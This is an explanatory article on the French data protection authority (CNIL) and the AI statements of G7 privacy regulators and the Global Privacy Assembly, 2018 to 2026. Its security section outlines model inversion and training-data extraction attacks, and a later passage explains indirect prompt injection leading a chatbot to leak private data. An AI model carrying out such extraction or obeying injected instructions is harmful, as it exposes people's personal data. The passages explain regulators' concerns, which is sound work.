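# The CNIL under Marie-Laure Denis in the AI statements of the G7 and global privacy regulators

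## The CNIL, its president and the two groups of privacy regulators

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is the French data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the law on personal data. Marie-Laure Denis has been its president since February 2019. In 2023 the CNIL joined two international positions on artificial intelligence. The privacy authorities of the G7 countries issued a statement on generative AI on 21 June, and in October the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, adopted resolutions on generative AI and on AI in employment. None of these texts is law. Generative AI systems, which include chatbots, produce text, images, sound or other content.

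### The CNIL's powers

A data protection authority supervises everyone who handles personal data, from ministries to advertising firms. France created its authority, the CNIL, by a law of 6 January 1978. Since 2018 the CNIL has enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's binding data protection law. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent or the organisation's legitimate interest. Before a risky use, the organisation must also write an impact assessment, which analyses the dangers to the people whose data it uses.

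Article 58 of the GDPR lets every national authority demand information, inspect premises, issue reprimands, order a company to change how it uses data, limit or forbid that use, and impose fines. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In January 2024, Denis gave figures for how the CNIL uses these powers in written answers to the National Assembly's law committee (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, 2024). The CNIL received 16,109 complaints in 2023 and imposed 42 sanctions, up from 11 in 2018. It carries out 300 to 400 formal investigations a year. Since 2019 it had imposed 103 sanctions totalling €594 million, including €510 million from ten decisions against the largest digital companies. She added that the CNIL's power is limited because most of the very large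 non-European companies have their European headquarters in another EU country, so it has to press the authority there to investigate.

A College of 18 members, not the president alone, adopts the CNIL's opinions and guidelines, so these do not necessarily reflect Denis's personal views. Clusif (2019), a French information-security association, lists the members as four members of parliament, six representatives of the highest courts, two members of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, five qualified outsiders, and the head of the commission on access to administrative documents.

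### Marie-Laure Denis and her 2024 answers

Denis is a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and had already sat on the regulators for broadcasting, telecoms and energy. She succeeded Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, as Global Data Review's *French government appoints new CNIL president* reported, and her first five-year term began on 2 February 2019. President Macron proposed her again on 21 November 2023. The law committees of both houses of parliament heard her on 17 January 2024 and gave favourable opinions, and a decree of 30 January reappointed her for five years, as the CNIL (2024) announced. She was still in office on 15 April 2026, when a committee of inquiry questioned her, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026).

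Denis's written answers of 15 January 2024 are the fullest account of her views on AI from this period. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, a regulation on AI systems. Denis argued that the act would complement the GDPR, not replace it, so a system that uses personal data would have to satisfy both. She saw one certain role for the CNIL and two possible ones. It would explain how the GDPR applies to AI, check compliance and handle complaints. It might also serve as France's single point of contact under the new act, and it might supervise particular kinds of system, especially biometric ones and those that the state uses for its sovereign functions.

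Denis was careful about the second role. She wrote that the choice belonged to the government, but that the CNIL already had the skills and was used to working with regulators in other fields. She added that the Conseil d'État had proposed the CNIL for a similar role in August 2022. Her answer, given two days before a hearing on her reappointment, was partly a case for her own institution.

Her remarks on cooperation abroad were almost entirely about Europe. She called the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities coordinate, the "first circle" of cooperation. By her count, it had produced 68 guidelines and 11 binding decisions since 2018. Most of the decisions were addressed to the Irish authority and concerned the American technology giants. She said that cooperation under the GDPR worked, but that authorities were increasingly turning to the dispute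 procedure. Beyond Europe, she discussed transfers of personal data to the United States, which were now covered by an EU decision of July 2023 that bound the authorities.

Denis mentioned neither the G7 authorities nor the Global Privacy Assembly, although the CNIL had joined both groups' texts only months earlier. The committee had asked about EU counterparts and American data transfers, not wider groups, so the omission is weak evidence of how she ranked them. It does fit the legal position, since the EDPB is the only one of the three that can settle a dispute between authorities with a binding decision.

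### The two groups and the weight of their texts

The G7 Roundtable is the younger and much smaller of the two groups. It grew out of "Data Free Flow with Trust", a G7 programme on moving data across borders. *G7-Roundtable*, a page of the German federal authority (BfDI), traces the programme to a 2019 speech by the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe. The Roundtable first met on 7 and 8 September 2021, under the British information commissioner Elizabeth Denham. Its members are the authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the Federal Trade Commission for the United States. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, take part for the EU. The chair changes every year with the G7 presidency; it was Japan's turn in 2023 and the CNIL's in 2026.

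The CNIL's *G7 2026* (2026) lists three aims for the Roundtable: to exchange information, to let the heads of the authorities discuss strategy, and to seek common positions "as far as possible". That wording suggests agreement among those present, not a vote that could override one of them. The texts are likewise joint declarations by their signatories, who each apply a different law. The first communiqué, the G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2021), opens with "We, the data protection and privacy authorities of the G7 member countries".

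The Global Privacy Assembly dates from 1979 and has much more procedure. It was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) until 2019. By 2021 it connected more than 130 authorities, according to its *Welcome Kit* (2021). To join, an authority must be a public body created by law, supervise privacy law as one of its main tasks, have adequate legal powers, and be independent. The law it works under must also be compatible with the main international instruments on data protection.

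The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2020) set out how a resolution comes about:

- A member or a working group submits a draft, normally at least eight weeks before the yearly closed session, so that all members can read it and propose amendments.
- The draft needs at least four co-sponsors, as far as possible from different regions and legal traditions.
- The closed session debates it and tries for consensus. If that fails, a majority of the votes cast decides. Abstentions do not count, and each country has one vote however many authorities it sends.
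- A member that votes against can have its dissent recorded in the resolution itself.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) contains the same provisions. Its list of amendments shows no change to them between 2018 and 2024, so they governed the votes of October 2023.

Very little is compulsory after a resolution is adopted. The sponsor must name a contact person for a year. Members are "encouraged" to tell the secretariat what they have done at home as a result, but the rules contain no penalty for doing nothing, and members are free to ignore a resolution whether they voted for or against it. The Assembly has no legal status, and under its rules there is "no compelling need" for it in the short term.

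Companies belong to neither group, and no treaty or statute gives either group authority over them. A company that disregards a resolution does not break the law by doing so, and the CNIL can fine it only if the same conduct also breaches the GDPR or French law. The overlap may well be large in Europe, where much of what privacy regulators jointly ask for is already an obligation, but it is much smaller in a country without a comparable law. The texts are useful in practice because they give authorities a shared reading of principles, which each can then apply, or argue for, under its own law.

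### The 2018 Declaration and the AI Working Group

The CNIL was involved in the Assembly's work on AI before Denis arrived. The authorities adopted the ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The CNIL wrote it with the EDPS and Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, and fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it, including those of Canada, Mexico, Hong Kong and the Philippines.

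The Declaration has six principles. AI systems should be fair, which includes using data only in ways compatible with the purpose of its collection and considering effects on groups as well as individuals. Those responsible should stay vigilant and accountable, for example through audits and impact assessments. Systems should become more transparent and intelligible, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Designers should build in privacy from the start. Individuals should be able to exercise their rights, including the right to challenge an automated decision that significantly affects them. Unlawful bias and discrimination should be reduced. The authorities also called for common international principles of governance because AI crosses borders.

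A public consultation followed and drew 17 submissions, eight of them from companies or their associations and none from the Asia-Pacific region. The ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019) summarises them. All supported the principles in general but disagreed about their scope. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, thought that effects on groups were too hard to assess and that privacy authorities should not take on the task. A joint submission from eight Latin American organisations took the opposite view, citing systems that use biased databases to predict where in a city crime will happen. On transparency, the think tank CIPL objected that it is not practically possible to explain why certain complex algorithms reach a given result, and wanted human review and means of redress to count as alternatives. That objection applies more strongly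 to today's large language models than it did to most systems of 2018.

The Declaration also created a permanent body, the Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence, or AI Working Group. It held its first call in January 2019, with the CNIL, the EDPS and the Hong Kong authority as co-chairs. The CNIL took on a survey, with the Greek authority, of how well equipped privacy regulators were to deal with AI. It also took on the drafting of a resolution on data protection as a condition of sustainable digital growth and AI innovation. The group planned to have the resolution ready in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted its timetable, and in July 2023 it still listed the subject among its upcoming work.

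By then the CNIL and the EDPS were the only two co-chairs. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the group's report of that month, lists 38 other member authorities and seven observers, including the OECD and the Red Cross. The group announced two draft resolutions for October. It said it was proposing the one on generative AI because developers were releasing such systems to the public "often without any pre-deployment assessment".

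### ChatGPT, the Italian order and the French plan

The working group's report refers to a public debate that ChatGPT had dominated, though it does not name the chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered a temporary limitation of OpenAI's data processing, the strongest kind of measure short of a permanent prohibition. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's grounds: OpenAI gave no notice to the people whose data it collected, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

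Press reports spoke of a ban. Strictly, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for the time being, and OpenAI then blocked access from Italy. The two sides met by video on 5 April, and six days later the authority stated its terms in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). There were nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April, and once OpenAI had carried out those seven the limitation would lapse:

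| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining the training and people's rights, for non-users too, and show it to users before they register | 30 April |
| Provide tools to object to the use of one's data, and to have false output about oneself corrected or, if that is technically impossible, the data deleted | 30 April |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April |
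| Ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors | 30 April |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May |

The third row concerns the hardest legal question, which the Garante did not answer. It excluded one legal basis, let OpenAI choose between two others, and kept the right to examine the choice later. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April while the inquiry continued, partly within a task force that the EDPB had set up for the purpose (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

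That inquiry ended in a fine of €15 million, which the Garante announced in December 2024. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the charges included that OpenAI had not shown it identified a legal basis before training began, and that it had not run the information campaign required by the April order. The court, the first to hear the case, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that it did so almost entirely on one procedural point, so the ruling offers little guidance on whether the training itself was lawful. The 2023 order, by contrast, had brought changes to the service within a month.

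The CNIL took a different approach. It had set up an AI department in January 2023, and on 16 May, five weeks before the G7 statement, it published an action plan. *Artificial intelligence* (2023) cites recent news about generative AI "such as ChatGPT" and sets out four strands of work. The CNIL would study how AI systems work and affect people, including how public web pages are harvested for training and what happens to the text users type into chatbots. It would publish guidance, because many companies had told it that they did not know how the GDPR applied to training. It would support French and European developers, for instance through its "sandbox", which offers tailored advice but does not exempt participants from any legal obligation. It would also audit systems and investigate complaints.

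The CNIL had already received several complaints against OpenAI and opened a control procedure, its term for a formal investigation, but it did not restrict the service. In the plan, it conceded that the legal framework for training and using generative AI still needed clarifying, and it promised the first recommendations from the summer of 2023. Meanwhile, its inspectors would check in particular whether companies had carried out an impact assessment, informed people and arranged for them to exercise their rights. Denis later summed up the CNIL's method for advertising cookies and mobile apps as "consult, clarify, check", and told the National Assembly that she wanted to extend it to other technologies. The AI plan already followed that order, which suits companies that want to comply but means people whose data has gone into a model wait longer for an answer.

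## The G7 authorities' 2023 statement on generative AI and their work up to 2026

Five weeks after the CNIL published its AI plan, the G7 Roundtable met in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023. Tanno Mieko of Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) chaired the meeting. The authorities adopted a general communiqué, an action plan for the coming year and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI*. One of the statement's seven paragraphs sets out what companies should do, and another sets out what the authorities would do.

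### Current law already applies

The rest of the statement depends on its third paragraph, a single sentence in which the authorities noted that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses", even while countries were writing laws specifically about AI. In June 2023, the EU had not finished its AI Act, and Canada was debating a bill of its own. The authorities were telling developers that they could not wait for those laws before protecting personal data.

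The next day, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a public symposium in Tokyo more bluntly that "AI is not a law-free zone." *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023), an account by the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that co-hosted the event, records her remark. John Edwards, the British information commissioner, said regulators were in a hurry because they had missed the moment when companies built the business models behind social media and online advertising, and he did not want them to miss this one.

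The authorities meant quite different laws by "current law". For the CNIL it was the GDPR, whereas the United States had no general federal privacy law in 2023, so the FTC relied mainly on consumer protection law and a statute on children's data. All the authorities could sign the sentence because each took it to mean its own law. The sentence also left open the hardest question, whether training a model is lawful, since a law can apply to training without settling that.

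### The eight areas of concern

The authorities listed eight areas in which risks to privacy may arise:

- **Legal authority** to use personal information, especially children's, in training data, in people's conversations with a system and in what the system produces.
- **Security** against attacks that recover personal information from a model or defeat its privacy safeguards.
- **Accuracy and fairness** of the personal information that a system generates.
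- **Transparency**, above all where a system makes decisions about people or helps to make them.
- **Technical documentation** throughout development, so that someone can assess whether the system complies with the law.
- **Individual rights** to see, correct and erase one's data, and to refuse fully automated decisions with significant effects.
- **Accountability** along the supply chain, especially where one company builds its model on another's.
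- **Limits on collection**, so that developers gather only the data necessary for the specified task.

The Future of Privacy Forum summarised the first item as a concern that the use of personal data "lacks legal authority" at all three stages. The authorities had been more careful, naming legal authority as an area of risk without declaring that any developer lacked it.

In the item on security, the authorities wrote of attacks that "invert" a model, which means working backwards from a trained model to the data behind it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training examples, and some examples leave a trace strong enough to recover. The classic target is a face recognition system that returns a name and a confidence score. The attacker submits a random image, notes the score for a certain person, changes the image slightly to raise that score, and repeats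 this many times. The result can be a recognisable likeness of someone in the training data, even if the attacker has never seen a photograph of that person.

An attacker targeting a language model usually looks for text that the model has memorised. One method is to enter the start of a likely passage, such as a name followed by "lives at", and collect many continuations. The attacker then keeps those that the model rates as unusually probable, because they are more likely to be copies of training text than inventions. Researchers often call this training data extraction to distinguish it from inversion proper. The statement covers both, since the authorities wrote of attempts to "extract or reproduce" personal information. Either attack can recover personal data from the model even after the developer has deleted the original dataset.

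That makes the rights to correction and erasure difficult to honour, and the authorities knew it. Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, vice-president of the Italian Garante, told the symposium that OpenAI had let users request the deletion of inaccurate information because the company said it could not technically correct errors. The statement calls for "technical and organizational measures" to address this problem but leaves developers to find them.

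The limit on collection is also difficult to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Unlike a payroll program, a chatbot has no single task, so its developer can argue that almost any text is useful for training. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said one of his chief concerns about such services was purpose limitation, the rule that ties data to the purpose of its collection. The authorities did not offer a test for what is "necessary" for such chatbots.

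### Demands on companies and promises by regulators

The sixth paragraph is for developers and providers, the companies that build generative AI systems and put them on the market. They should design privacy into new products from the start and record their choices in a privacy impact assessment. They must comply with existing laws and with recognised data protection principles such as data minimisation, transparency and accountability. They should also enable deployers, the organisations that use their systems, to meet their own obligations.

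The authorities used "must" only for compliance with laws and established principles, and "should" for everything else. In France the difference is small, because the GDPR already contains both duties. The demand concerning deployers fits generative AI best. For example, a bank that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model cannot explain what the model was trained on, or remove a person's data from it, unless the developer helps.

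In the seventh paragraph, the authorities agreed that they needed more discussion and collaboration, and said they would keep exploring how best to protect privacy in their working groups on emerging technologies and on enforcement. They also planned to contribute to discussions of generative AI elsewhere and stress data protection there. They did not promise a joint investigation or joint guidance, and they set no date.

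The action plan that the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted at the same meeting repeats these promises almost word for word. Its other commitments are more definite. The authorities promised a glossary of terms for anonymised data and a case study on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns of real ones. The case study would show how health researchers could learn from synthetic prescription records without seeing anyone's real prescriptions. The authorities would also seek opportunities for joint or coordinated enforcement action on privacy issues "of global significance". They created a contact list and a standard form for requesting information from one another.

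Individual authorities were already doing more than the group had promised. The Garante had temporarily restricted ChatGPT, a step mentioned in the statement. Canada's federal commissioner had opened an investigation with provincial authorities in May, and the PPC had sent OpenAI a warning in June. About two weeks after the meeting, the press reported an FTC investigation.

### The CNIL's part in Tokyo

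Bertrand du Marais, a member of the CNIL's College, spoke for the CNIL at the symposium on 22 June. He probably also represented it at the Roundtable, since the other speakers were the G7 regulators who had just met. Neither the communiqué nor the Canadian and German accounts of the meeting name Denis.

Du Marais said that French law had banned automated decisions since 1978 and that the CNIL therefore had a long body of case law to draw on. Asked about the future AI Act, he said the CNIL did not know what the legislative process would produce but had started to prepare. French law had already made the CNIL the supervisory and certification authority for AI at the 2024 Olympic Games.

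The CNIL's main work in the Roundtable was on transfers of data between countries. According to the *G7 DPAs' Communiqué* (2023), it co-chaired the working group on this subject, "Data Free Flow with Trust", with Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Canada chaired the group on emerging technologies, which took up generative AI. The statement on generative AI names no drafter. In *G7 data protection and privacy authorities issue a joint statement* (2023), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said it had led that group's work, "specifically on de-identification and anonymization", but did not claim to have written the statement. The record therefore supports calling the CNIL a party to the statement but does not show that the CNIL wrote it.

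### Rome, October 2024

The Garante hosted the next Roundtable on 10 and 11 October 2024. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, and governments had to decide which bodies would enforce it. The G7 authorities responded with their *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), which repeated the 2023 premise that current law applies but addressed policymakers instead of companies. They wrote that data protection authorities "must be included" in the governance of AI and that governments should give them enough staff and money for it.

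The authorities argue that personal data is at the core of AI development, so they already supervise an essential part of it. They also have experience applying principles that AI laws share, such as fairness, transparency and security. They can examine a system while a company is developing it and once it is in use, and so catch a problem before it spreads. They are also independent of government and already put the protection of individuals first.

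This is a good case for giving the authorities a role, but a weaker one for putting them "at the forefront", as they also asked. Some dangers of AI, such as a fault in an industrial machine, have little to do with personal data. The authorities acknowledged that they would have to cooperate with regulators of competition, consumer protection and communications. They were also arguing for their own powers and budgets, much as Denis had done for the CNIL in January.

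A second text, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024), was closer to what the authorities had promised in Tokyo. The *G7 DPAs' Communiqué* (2024) presents it as continuing the commitments of the 2023 statement. The Garante and the Canadian authority led work on the text, which gives examples of the risks that AI poses to children's privacy and calls on those responsible to act. The authorities also delivered the glossary and the synthetic data study on time.

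The authorities' work on enforcement had mainly produced documents. The ICO had signed cooperation agreements with its Japanese, German and EU counterparts, and the group had compiled a description of representative cases. The communiqué reports no joint action against a generative AI company. The *G7 DPAs' Action Plan* (2024), which covered the following year, no longer gives generative AI its own heading. Under the plan, the authorities would exchange knowledge about AI, follow new legislation and look for chances to act together on AI, biometrics and online tracking.

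The CNIL still co-chaired the data flows group, and with Germany's BfDI it led a comparison of two certification schemes for companies that send data abroad, the GDPR's and the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system. The two share principles such as purpose limitation and security, but differ on enforceability, redress for individuals and government access to data. The comparison did not concern AI, but it is the clearest recorded case of the CNIL leading G7 work before its presidency.

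### Ottawa and the plan for 2026

According to the CNIL's *Responsible innovation and the protection of minors* (2025), Denis and du Marais attended the June 2025 Roundtable in Canada in person. The heads of the authorities discussed the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI systems with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025) mentions artificial intelligence only in a remark about the world in which today's children are growing up. The authorities argued that people adopt new products when they trust them, so privacy can be "a driver of economic success". They encouraged companies to practise privacy by design even where no law requires it. The tone is persuasive, whereas in 2023 the authorities had reminded developers of their obligations.

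AI remained on the agenda of the emerging technologies group, which the ICO now chaired. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) reported that its members were sharing knowledge on AI, including "agentic AI". An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. For example, it might read a user's email, search the web and book a journey. The BfDI had replaced the CNIL as co-chair of the data flows group, alongside the ICO.

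The authorities met again by video on 9 and 10 December 2025 to settle their plan for 2026. In the plan, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) undertook only to watch for emerging technologies "that may warrant further collaboration", and gave AI agents, cybersecurity and smart glasses as examples. They did not commit to a statement, guidance or an investigation on AI agents. MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025), summarising a German press statement, reported a stronger commitment to "joint projects" in all three areas.

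### The CNIL's presidency and the Paris Roundtable

The CNIL took over the presidency of the Roundtable in 2026. According to the CNIL's *Overview* (2026), Japan and Germany co-chaired the working group on data flows, the ICO continued to chair the one on emerging technologies, and Japan and the United States co-chaired the one on enforcement. The CNIL chaired none of the three groups, but as president it could choose priorities for discussion, and it chose smart glasses as one of them.

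The Roundtable met in Paris on 25 and 26 June. Denis and du Marais again represented the CNIL, according to the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026). The guests included the Global Privacy Assembly, the OECD and the Korean authority, and two researchers from Inria, the French computer science institute, spoke about the technical and ethical challenges of AI. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026), itself one of three texts adopted in Paris, shows how far the authorities went on each subject:

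| Subject | Result in Paris | What the authorities promised next |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Joint statement | To exchange information and promote its principles, including to other regulators |
| Connected home devices and children | Joint paper | To keep identifying technologies that challenge privacy |
| Smart glasses | Discussion of a CNIL compendium | To strengthen cooperation and share knowledge |
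| AI agents | Discussion only | To continue sharing information |
| Deepfakes | Discussion only | Nothing specific |

Age assurance is any method a website uses to check or estimate a user's age. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement for Privacy-Preserving Age Assurance* (2026) warned against using it indiscriminately. It may be appropriate where a law sets a minimum age, or where less intrusive means cannot reduce a risk to children as effectively. The method must work, and websites should collect only the data they need for the check. They should not use that data to track or profile people, or reuse the result for another purpose.

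In Tokyo three years earlier, du Marais had listed the CNIL's much more specific preferences. It opposed collecting identity documents directly, estimating age from browsing history, and using biometric data to recognise a person. It also wanted websites to leave the age check to a third party. The joint statement does not rule out any of these methods and leaves open whether a third party should be involved.

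The authorities' *Joint Paper on Connected Home Devices and Children's Privacy* (2026) is more practical. The ICO led the work, most of which was done in 2025. The paper covers smart televisions, voice assistants and connected toys, and contains ten principles for manufacturers and the companies that work with them. Location tracking and behavioural advertising should be off by default. A device that can listen should make it obvious when it is collecting personal data, and a device without a screen needs some other clear way to inform a child. Manufacturers should take responsibility for data they share with suppliers.

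The authorities identified four possible difficulties with AI agents: the systems' autonomy, their increasingly complex supply chains, automated decisions and the shrinking role of people. The 2023 statement already covered two of these, in its points on accountability between companies and the right to refuse fully automated decisions. The premise that current law applies also covers agents, but the authorities did not work out how those principles apply when, for example, an agent passes a user's data to several other services without asking. They had adopted the 2023 statement about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but in Paris, a year after putting AI agents on their agenda, they were still improving their "collective knowledge".

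The authorities discussed deepfakes, specifically realistic fake images and videos of real people, particularly intimate images of children. They noted the steps some of them had taken to enforce the law and remind developers of it, but agreed on no joint measure. They also welcomed a Japanese project to collect their public enforcement cases in one place. The FTC will chair the next Roundtable, in the United States in 2027.

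### The smart glasses compendium

The CNIL's contribution to the Paris meeting was a compendium, *Smart glasses* (2026). The other authorities "take note" of it in the communiqué and used it as the basis for their discussion, but did not adopt it as a common position. Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but may contain a camera, a microphone and a link to an AI assistant that can describe what the wearer sees. The CNIL described their uses, from surgery to help for people with poor sight, and brought together what privacy regulators had written about the risks.

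Most of the problems concern bystanders. People notice when someone holds up a phone to film them, but may not notice a pair of glasses. Manufacturers fit a small light that shows when the camera is on, yet some authorities doubt that it gives enough warning, because nobody has tested it comprehensively in the field. Getting consent from everyone in the background can be practically impossible. European law does not apply to purely personal or household use, but a wearer who posts a recording publicly will usually need a legal basis, as a company does.

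A manufacturer may also want to train its AI models on the recordings. The compendium notes that this is a new purpose, so the company needs separate legal grounds for it and must inform users. It also describes a California class action whose plaintiffs accuse Meta of failing to disclose that its glasses send videos to contractors for human review.

The national approaches are uneven. Canada advises people to choose devices with a physical cover for the camera. Japan's rules on facial recognition cameras require a business to specify its purpose clearly, even if it deletes the images at once. The ICO has accepted into its sandbox a smart-glasses app meant to help people with their memory. The compendium has no separate entry for the recommendations of the American, German or Italian authorities. Much of the European material dates from 2014 to 2019, before today's AI assistants, and the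 CNIL acknowledged that some of it may be out of date. The compendium is a useful starting point for a common position, which the CNIL hoped would follow.

The CNIL also wrote a warning about smart glasses for the general public. The French version was online before the Roundtable, and the English one, also called *Smart glasses* (2026), followed on 29 June. In a CNIL survey of 2,128 adults in France in January, 67% thought such glasses put people's privacy at risk. The CNIL advised wearers to tell those around them when the glasses are in use, to switch them off wherever phones must be off, and to get consent before using pictures of other people. It also said it wanted to pursue the legal and technical questions through the EDPB.

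On 13 October 2026, the CNIL announced on its *News* page that the EDPB had adopted a statement on smart glasses and published a report on their use for video recording and surveillance.

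## The Global Privacy Assembly's resolutions of October 2023

Four months after the Tokyo meeting, the Global Privacy Assembly held its annual conference in Bermuda, from 15 to 20 October 2023. About 330 people attended, according to the conference report (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025). On Monday, OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, sat on a public panel about AI with Philippe Dufresne of Canada and Guido Scorza of Italy, whose authorities were both investigating OpenAI. On Friday, the members met in closed session and adopted seven resolutions, two of them on AI. The agenda allowed only 45 minutes for all seven, so members had probably done most of the negotiating in working groups beforehand.

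### The drafting and the CNIL's part

Both AI resolutions came from the AI Working Group, which the CNIL and the EDPS co-chaired. The employment resolution took more than a year. Britain's ICO, with the German BfDI and the Italian Garante, surveyed the Assembly's members in spring 2022, presented the results at that year's conference and then prepared a draft. The generative AI resolution was a response to the events of 2023 and was prepared without a survey.

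In July, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) criticised the release of systems "often without any pre-deployment assessment". By October this had become "often with insufficient pre-deployment assessment". The new wording is milder but easier to defend, since some developers had published tests of their models.

The CNIL was one of 19 co-sponsors of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), which the EDPS alone sponsored. It was also one of 12 co-sponsors of the Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023), which the ICO, the BfDI and the Garante sponsored. A resolution normally needs only four co-sponsors, so either text could have gone forward without the CNIL.

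The CNIL says in *45th Global Privacy Assembly* that it helped draft several of the resolutions, including those on AI. Neither AI resolution attributes particular passages to any authority. As co-chair, the CNIL had more opportunity to shape them than most co-sponsors did, but nobody has published a drafting history that would show how much it used that opportunity.

Bertrand du Marais, the College member responsible for international matters, represented the CNIL in Bermuda. He presented the AI Working Group's report on 18 October. During the week he also spoke about data transfers and reported on the OECD, where he was the Assembly's observer. Denis did not represent the CNIL there, and the co-sponsorships are acts of the institution rather than statements by her.

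The authorities of six of the seven G7 countries co-sponsored the generative AI resolution, along with those of Korea, Argentina, Morocco, Israel and others. The exception, the American FTC, belonged to the working group but sponsored neither AI resolution.

### Nine principles for generative AI

The Assembly welcomed the G7 statement and repeated its premise that current law already applies to generative AI. It then set out nine principles:

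| Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Identify a legal basis for collecting data, training on it, handling users' conversations and producing content, even if the data is public |
| Purpose | Use data only for specific, legitimate purposes that people could reasonably expect; do not build systems with considerable potential for unfair or discriminatory treatment |
| Data minimisation | Collect only what the purpose requires; aim to reduce energy consumption |
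| Accuracy | Use reliable and representative data; filter out false or misleading content; make no unsupported claims about accuracy |
| Transparency | Explain how, when and why training uses personal data; document the datasets; tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them |
| Security | Protect systems against attack and reduce the risk of misuse, such as deepfakes and phishing |
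| Privacy by design and default | Carry out impact assessments throughout a system's life, and again after any major change in what it can do |
| Rights | Let people see, correct and erase their data, and refuse automated decisions with significant effects |
| Accountability | Make clear who is responsible for what; keep technical documentation; allow external audits |

The headings are traditional data protection principles, and the G7 authorities had raised most of the same subjects in June, but the Assembly's text is much more specific and often more demanding. The Assembly used "must" for many practical steps, while the G7 authorities had used it only for compliance with existing laws and principles.

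One of these is that developers "must establish that generative AI systems are both legal and safe" before launching them. The Garante had intervened in the case of ChatGPT four months after its launch, when millions of people were already using it. The Assembly did not define "safe" or name a body to which developers must prove safety, so a company could claim to have met the demand through a purely internal review.

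The condition for training is clearer. Developers may use personal data to train a system only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after an impact assessment. The Assembly's reason was that a system could foreseeably reproduce information from its training data in its output. Like the G7 statement, the condition leaves open what is necessary for a chatbot that has no single purpose.

The Assembly was also blunter than the G7 authorities about scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The G7 authorities had only listed it as an area of risk, but the Assembly said it was concerned about the "indiscriminate collection of personal data" from public sources "without legal authority". This comes close to an accusation, although the Assembly named no company.

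Developers, providers and deployers should document where a dataset came from, what legal authority and licences cover it, and how they filtered or changed it. They should also let outsiders examine how a model works, test its output for errors and bias, and recommend improvements. Without such access, a regulator or researcher must rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

Another addition concerns "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a chatbot will later read. If the chatbot cannot distinguish these instructions from its user's, it may follow them and, for example, send private information to the attacker. The Assembly asked for specific protection against this, especially in systems with access to outside data.

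Some demands would be very hard to meet. For example, developers, providers and deployers "must take measures to review and filter" training data to exclude false or misleading information. Nobody can check billions of web pages individually, and people disagree about what is misleading. A developer can remove known spam and unreliable websites, which is probably the most a regulator could reasonably expect.

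A more general weakness is that the Assembly addressed most demands to developers, providers and deployers together. For example, a hospital that rents a chatbot cannot document a dataset it has never seen. The authorities called for a clear division of responsibility along the supply chain but mostly left the companies to decide it. They also qualified some demands with phrases such as "where provided by law" to allow for differences between national laws.

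### What the members promised

The Assembly closed the resolution with ten points that vary widely in strength. The members committed to applying and enforcing privacy law in the context of generative AI, collaborating, and sharing news of developments in their countries through the AI Working Group. They would also continue monitoring new risks and "aim to" advise on legislation.

The Assembly also called on companies to treat privacy as a fundamental right and build trustworthy systems, and encouraged them to train their staff. It encouraged its members to raise public awareness and called on them to coordinate enforcement. The members would "consider" presenting an interim report in 2024, and further policy documents or resolutions in 2025.

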